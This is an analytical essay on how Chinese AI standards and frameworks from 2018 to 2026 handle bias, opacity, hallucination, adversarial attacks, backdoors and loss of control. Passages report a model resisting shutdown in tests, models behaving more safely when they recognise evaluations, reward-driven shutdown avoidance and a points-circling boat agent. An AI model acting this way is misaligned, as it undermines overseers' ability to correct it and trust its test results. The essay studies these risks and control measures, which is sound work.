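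The argument uses "bias" in two senses. Every learning algorithm needs assumptions, such as that similar applicants tend to repay at similar rates, but this doesn't mean that every algorithm must make more mistakes about women than about men. Xu also concedes that when an algorithm ranks people or things, the developer's criteria express a preference that favours some at the expense of others. Such criteria are as open to criticism as the choice to minimise the average error.

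The argument that opacity is an innate defect has a similar weakness. Xu lists trade secrecy as an ethically neutral cause of opacity, along with complexity and the difficulty of reading code. But a company that hides its model chooses to do so, as does one that uses a neural network where a readable model would work. Xu's argument is stronger for large networks that even their developers cannot explain.

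Fairness is the clearest example of why the technical question cannot come first. CAICT's framework lists several methods. One alters the training data so that attributes have the same distribution in every group, which brings loan approval rates closer together. Another sets a different approval threshold for each group, which can give reliable borrowers in every group the same chance of a loan. CAICT offered no rule for choosing between these methods, and they can conflict even when a model makes no mistakes.

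Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a bank loan, and that 80 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 120 people. Every reliable borrower gets a loan, but the approval rates are 80 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B. If the bank wants equal rates and still makes 120 loans, it has to approve 60 people from each group, which means refusing 20 reliable borrowers in group A and lending to 20 people in group B who will not repay.

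Better data cannot settle which result is fair, because the model already predicts correctly who will repay. The answer depends on value judgements about questions such as why fewer people in group B can repay, whether past discrimination contributed, and who should bear the cost of making up for it. No technical repair satisfies both measures, which Xu could say proves the point. But the bank still has to choose a measure and build that choice into the model's objective or threshold before anyone applies, so ethics is part of design as well as what comes afterwards.

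Xu's own remedy is "envelopment", an idea from the Dutch scholar Scott Robbins, which means restricting where a system operates and what inputs and outputs it may have, so that its flaws do less damage. For example, a bank could let the model approve loans but require a person to review every refusal. This might help some reliable applicants whom the model would have refused, and it works even if nobody can explain the model. But the reviewer needs to know what makes a refusal fair, and so still has to choose between the same two measures.

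## What has become of the category in standards and frameworks since 2023?

The standard for assessing machine-learning algorithms that TC260 was drafting in 2020 came out on 6 August 2023 as GB/T 42888-2023 and took effect on 1 March 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), to which TC260 belongs, issued it under the title *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms*. The standard contains security requirements, methods for checking them, and a procedure for the whole assessment.

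### From a category to an assessment

The standard has one chapter of requirements and assessment methods for companies that develop an algorithm and another for companies that use one to provide a service. If a software firm builds a credit model and a bank runs it on applicants, the chapter on technology covers the firm and the chapter on services covers the bank. This division suits a problem like bias, because the firm can compare error rates on its own test data, but only the bank knows whom it turns away.

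SAMR and SAC divide an algorithm's life into five stages: design and development, verification and validation, deployment and running, maintenance and upgrade, and retirement. Services generally belong to the deployment stage. The assessor prepares, draws up a plan, carries it out, determines the results and writes a report. Two annexes apply the same approach to recommendation services, which use algorithms to generate, personalise, rank, or search and filter content, or to make scheduling decisions. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover the same five types of algorithm.

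CAICT sorted the risks in its category by what goes wrong. The main chapters of the standard are organized by provider and service instead, so an assessor can tell whom to assess and when, but no main chapter is devoted to "bias" or "black box".

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies need not follow unless a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. SAMR and SAC intended this standard to guide providers and serve as a reference for regulators.

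At least one local body has built on GB/T 42888. In November 2025, the cybersecurity association of Sichuan province (四川省网络空间安全协会, 2025) issued an assessment standard that is consistent with it but adds a chapter on testing with adversarial attacks. The association also wrote separate requirements for models that classify inputs and models that generate content. This makes sense because a tester can count how often an altered picture changes a classifier's label, whereas a question to a chatbot may have many acceptable answers.

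### Six risks in place of four failures

In May 2023 TC260 published *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*, which builds explicitly on the 2019 edition and adds the risks that generative AI poses to online ideology, data and personal information. On 9 September 2024 the committee released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which it wrote to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023.

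Framework 1.0 divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. It groups the inherent risks by whether they concern data, systems, or models and algorithms. The models and algorithms group is closest to CAICT's 2018 category.

| Model and algorithm risk in Framework 1.0 | TC260's description | Closest failure of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Outputs that people can neither predict nor trace | Black box |
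| Bias and discrimination | Developers' prejudices or poor data affect results | Bias |
| Robustness | Changing conditions or interference cause errors | Adversarial example, in part |
| Stealing and tampering | Attackers copy or alter a model, or plant a backdoor | None |
| Unreliable output | A model presents invented content as fact | None |
| Adversarial attack | Specially made inputs mislead a model | Adversarial example |

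TC260 kept its 2019 distinction between weak robustness and the attacks that exploit it. It blamed weak robustness on the size and non-linearity of neural networks, although small changes to the input can fool linear models too.

TC260 also mentioned bias outside the model group, in connection with unvaried training data, careless labelling, generated content, and the sorting of people into groups that receive worse treatment. An auditor who checks all these entries will probably find more bias than one who checks only the algorithm.

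Huawei described both model theft and backdoors in 2018, and TC260 listed model theft in 2019, so these risks were new in 2024 only by comparison with CAICT's category. Putting the two in one entry combines risks with different victims, since theft mainly hurts the model's owner, while a backdoor can hurt anyone who relies on the model's output.

Unreliable output, which includes hallucination, is a more important addition. It reflects the move from systems that mostly classify, rank or recommend to systems that write. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. That objective rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so an invented court case with a plausible name and date may score as well as a real one. Later training can reward correct answers, but only where someone can check them. Hallucination can therefore be a design error in the 2018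 white paper's sense, an objective that leaves something out, although TC260 did not make this connection. Gaps in the training data also contribute to hallucination.

Framework 1.0 has no separate entry for design errors. TC260 listed logical flaws in software toolkits, which are ordinary bugs, and wrong decisions in fields such as traffic and medicine, which are consequences. Neither entry covers a badly chosen objective.

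In the closest passage, TC260 warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. It lists this among the ethical risks of AI applications, but the cause could lie in training, before anyone applies the system. If training rewards a system only for finishing a task, and being switched off would prevent that, the system can score higher by avoiding shutdown.

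The corresponding section on remedies has only two measures for all six model and algorithm risks, which are to improve explainability and predictability and to adopt secure development standards that remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible. Measures against tampering and false output appear under application risks. TC260 also wanted explanations that accurately reflect how a system reaches its results, which researchers cannot yet supply for large neural networks. CAICT's 2020 framework was more specific about techniques.

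### Control and grading in Framework 2.0

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to the official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it builds on the 2024 version. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the work under the CAC's guidance.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists a third category, derivative risks, among the main changes. These are the wider effects of using AI on a large scale, such as job losses, energy demand and the amplification of bias. (Geopolitechs says Framework 1.0 had the same three categories, but the framework's text has only two.) The new category covers effects that an audit of a single model would miss. For example, people wrongly rejected by one bank's model can apply elsewhere, unless most other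 banks have bought the same model.

The warning about loss of control changed little. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage in which TC260 again raised the possibility that AI might replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. The response to this risk changed more. Framework 2.0 has a new principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix that calls for ultimate human control and value alignment, meaning that a system's goals should fit human values. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), TC260 also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

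An emergency stop helps only after somebody has noticed the problem, which may take years with a biased lending model. Value alignment is closer to the design errors described in the 2018 white paper, and closer still to CESI's demand that year that design goals agree with the interests and morals of most people, though the documents state no link. The emphasis on self-awareness is less helpful, since a system can pursue a bad objective without it, as the boat-race agent did when it circled for points.

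Framework 2.0 also grades risk, which CAICT's 2018 list of six types did not. An assessor considers where people use the system, how intelligent it is and at what scale it operates, then assigns one of five levels, from low to extremely serious. Bias might therefore rank low in a small film recommender and much higher in a national credit system. Scale can be a questionable guide, however, because a system that affects few people, such as a diagnostic model in one rural hospital, can still cause deaths.

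TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt the grades. Sheehan and Singer found the system rather high-level and bureaucratic, but reported that TC260 was already recruiting organisations to draft a formal grading standard ten days after the release. Neither version of the framework is binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and regulation much faster than the United States does. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. It is less certain which of the nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 will get priority, because control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far.

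In January 2026, TC260 released for comment the general rules of a practice guide on the security of AI applications. The drafters included bodies responsible for health, education and transport data, as well as two of China's largest banks. Their involvement fits the plan to adapt safety rules to each sector.

### What generative AI services have to pass

GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (SAMR and SAC, 2025), has the most exact requirements and took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk in training data and generated content, and requires that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output contain none of them.

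Nine of the 31 concern discrimination. Eight cover ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, and the ninth covers other kinds. A provider's test bank should have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each type of discrimination. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, some of them about gender, age, occupation and health, so a chatbot cannot do well simply by declining to discuss these subjects.

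This test of bias finds discriminatory sentences, but it would miss a chatbot that politely gives less accurate medical advice to people who write in a regional dialect. The 90 percent threshold also applies to all the questions together, with no separate minimum for each type. If an assessor asks 2,000 questions, 450 of them about discrimination, a model that passes all the others can fail 200 of the 450, or 44 percent, and still reach the threshold.

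The requirements on accuracy and reliability are looser. Providers must use technical measures to reduce errors and bring content closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". Mainstream perception is a poor measure of truth where most people are mistaken. Reliability here means well-organised content that helps the user. The list of 31 risks includes inaccurate and unhelpful answers, but ties them to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance.

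SAMR and SAC also require providers to monitor inputs for adversarial attacks and to inspect models regularly for backdoors. They require less to address the black box problem. Providers must publish summary information about their models and algorithms, which reduces secrecy but does not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

One clause is relevant to design errors, although it does not use the term. It requires providers to treat the safety of generated content as one of the main indicators of quality during training. In effect, they have to add a penalty for unsafe content, but this does not help with harms that nobody has listed.

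GB/T 45654 is another recommended standard, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company that wants to register a chatbot has a practical reason to follow it. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

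### Commitments and new tests from CAICT

CAICT has concentrated on what companies can do themselves. In December 2024 its AI institute published a report that divided risk governance into four steps: set up an overall governance system, identify risks, assess them and respond. CAICT wanted companies to build these steps into the development and use of their products.

That month CAICT also drafted the AI Safety Commitments and released them through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry group. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed them, and by January 2026 there were 22 signatories, according to CAICT. The commitments cover risk management, the security of models, data and infrastructure, transparency, and research on frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of what they had done. These accounts let outsiders compare the companies, but the scheme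 relies on self-discipline, and each company can choose what to leave out.

CAICT's January 2026 report lists four earlier CAICT publications as its foundations, the oldest being the 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI. The list omits the *AI Security White Paper* of 2018, but the 2018 and 2026 documents still overlap heavily in subject matter. The 2026 report discusses unexplainable models, biased data, hallucination, attacks and uncontrollable behaviour under endogenous risks.

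In CAICT's tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10 percent of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 percent. These rates depend heavily on the questions asked. A test about obscure historical dates will produce more errors than one about capital cities. CAICT acknowledged that hallucination and bias are hard to measure in a standard way.

Attacks have become easier to attempt. The fast gradient sign method requires computing a gradient, but anyone can try to get around a chatbot's restrictions using ordinary language. CAICT concluded that this had increased attackers' advantage over defenders, who must protect data, models and development processes separately.

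As an example of uncontrollable behaviour, CAICT cited an experiment by the research group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, despite instructions to allow it. CAICT discussed this alongside emergence, in which large models develop abilities that nobody predicted. The resistance could also have come from a wrong objective, if training rewarded the model only for finishing its tasks.

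CAICT also cited research in which models with strong reasoning abilities behaved more safely during tests than in ordinary use. This is a problem for the shared libraries of test samples that the 2018 white paper recommended, because a model that recognises a test may pass it without being safe. CAICT's newer suggestions include disguising tests as routine tasks, monitoring a model's written reasoning together with its answers, and misleading the model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use.

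### Security of decisions and of rules

On 23 July 2026, the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed an interview about algorithms that take part in decisions. Wei Kai, head of CAICT's AI institute, defined such algorithms as secure if they are transparent and reliable enough to avoid major risks from a model's own inferences and decisions. Xiao Qian, deputy dean at Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, listed black boxes, biased data and hallucination among the limits of current technology.

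Xiao then distinguished "decision security" from "rule security". Decision security means preventing misjudgements and excessive trust in machines, even when nobody has attacked the network, leaked the data or supplied false information. Rule security means examining whether the goals, measures and priorities that developers write into an algorithm are reasonable. Neither Xiao nor Wei traced these ideas to the 2018 white paper, but rule security largely overlaps with the paper's design errors. Xiao went further by including the ranking of values, which a lender does at least implicitly when it chooses to minimise its average error.

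Whether an algorithm is fair or violates someone's rights is a question of values and institutions that engineers cannot settle alone. In People's Daily, Xiao therefore called for meaningful human judgement, with enough time to exercise it, in decisions about life, basic rights and major public interests. Xiao also called for a right of appeal for the people affected, and said that neither China nor other countries had a mature way to assign responsibility for algorithmic decisions. CAICT had asked legislators to close that gap eight years earlier.
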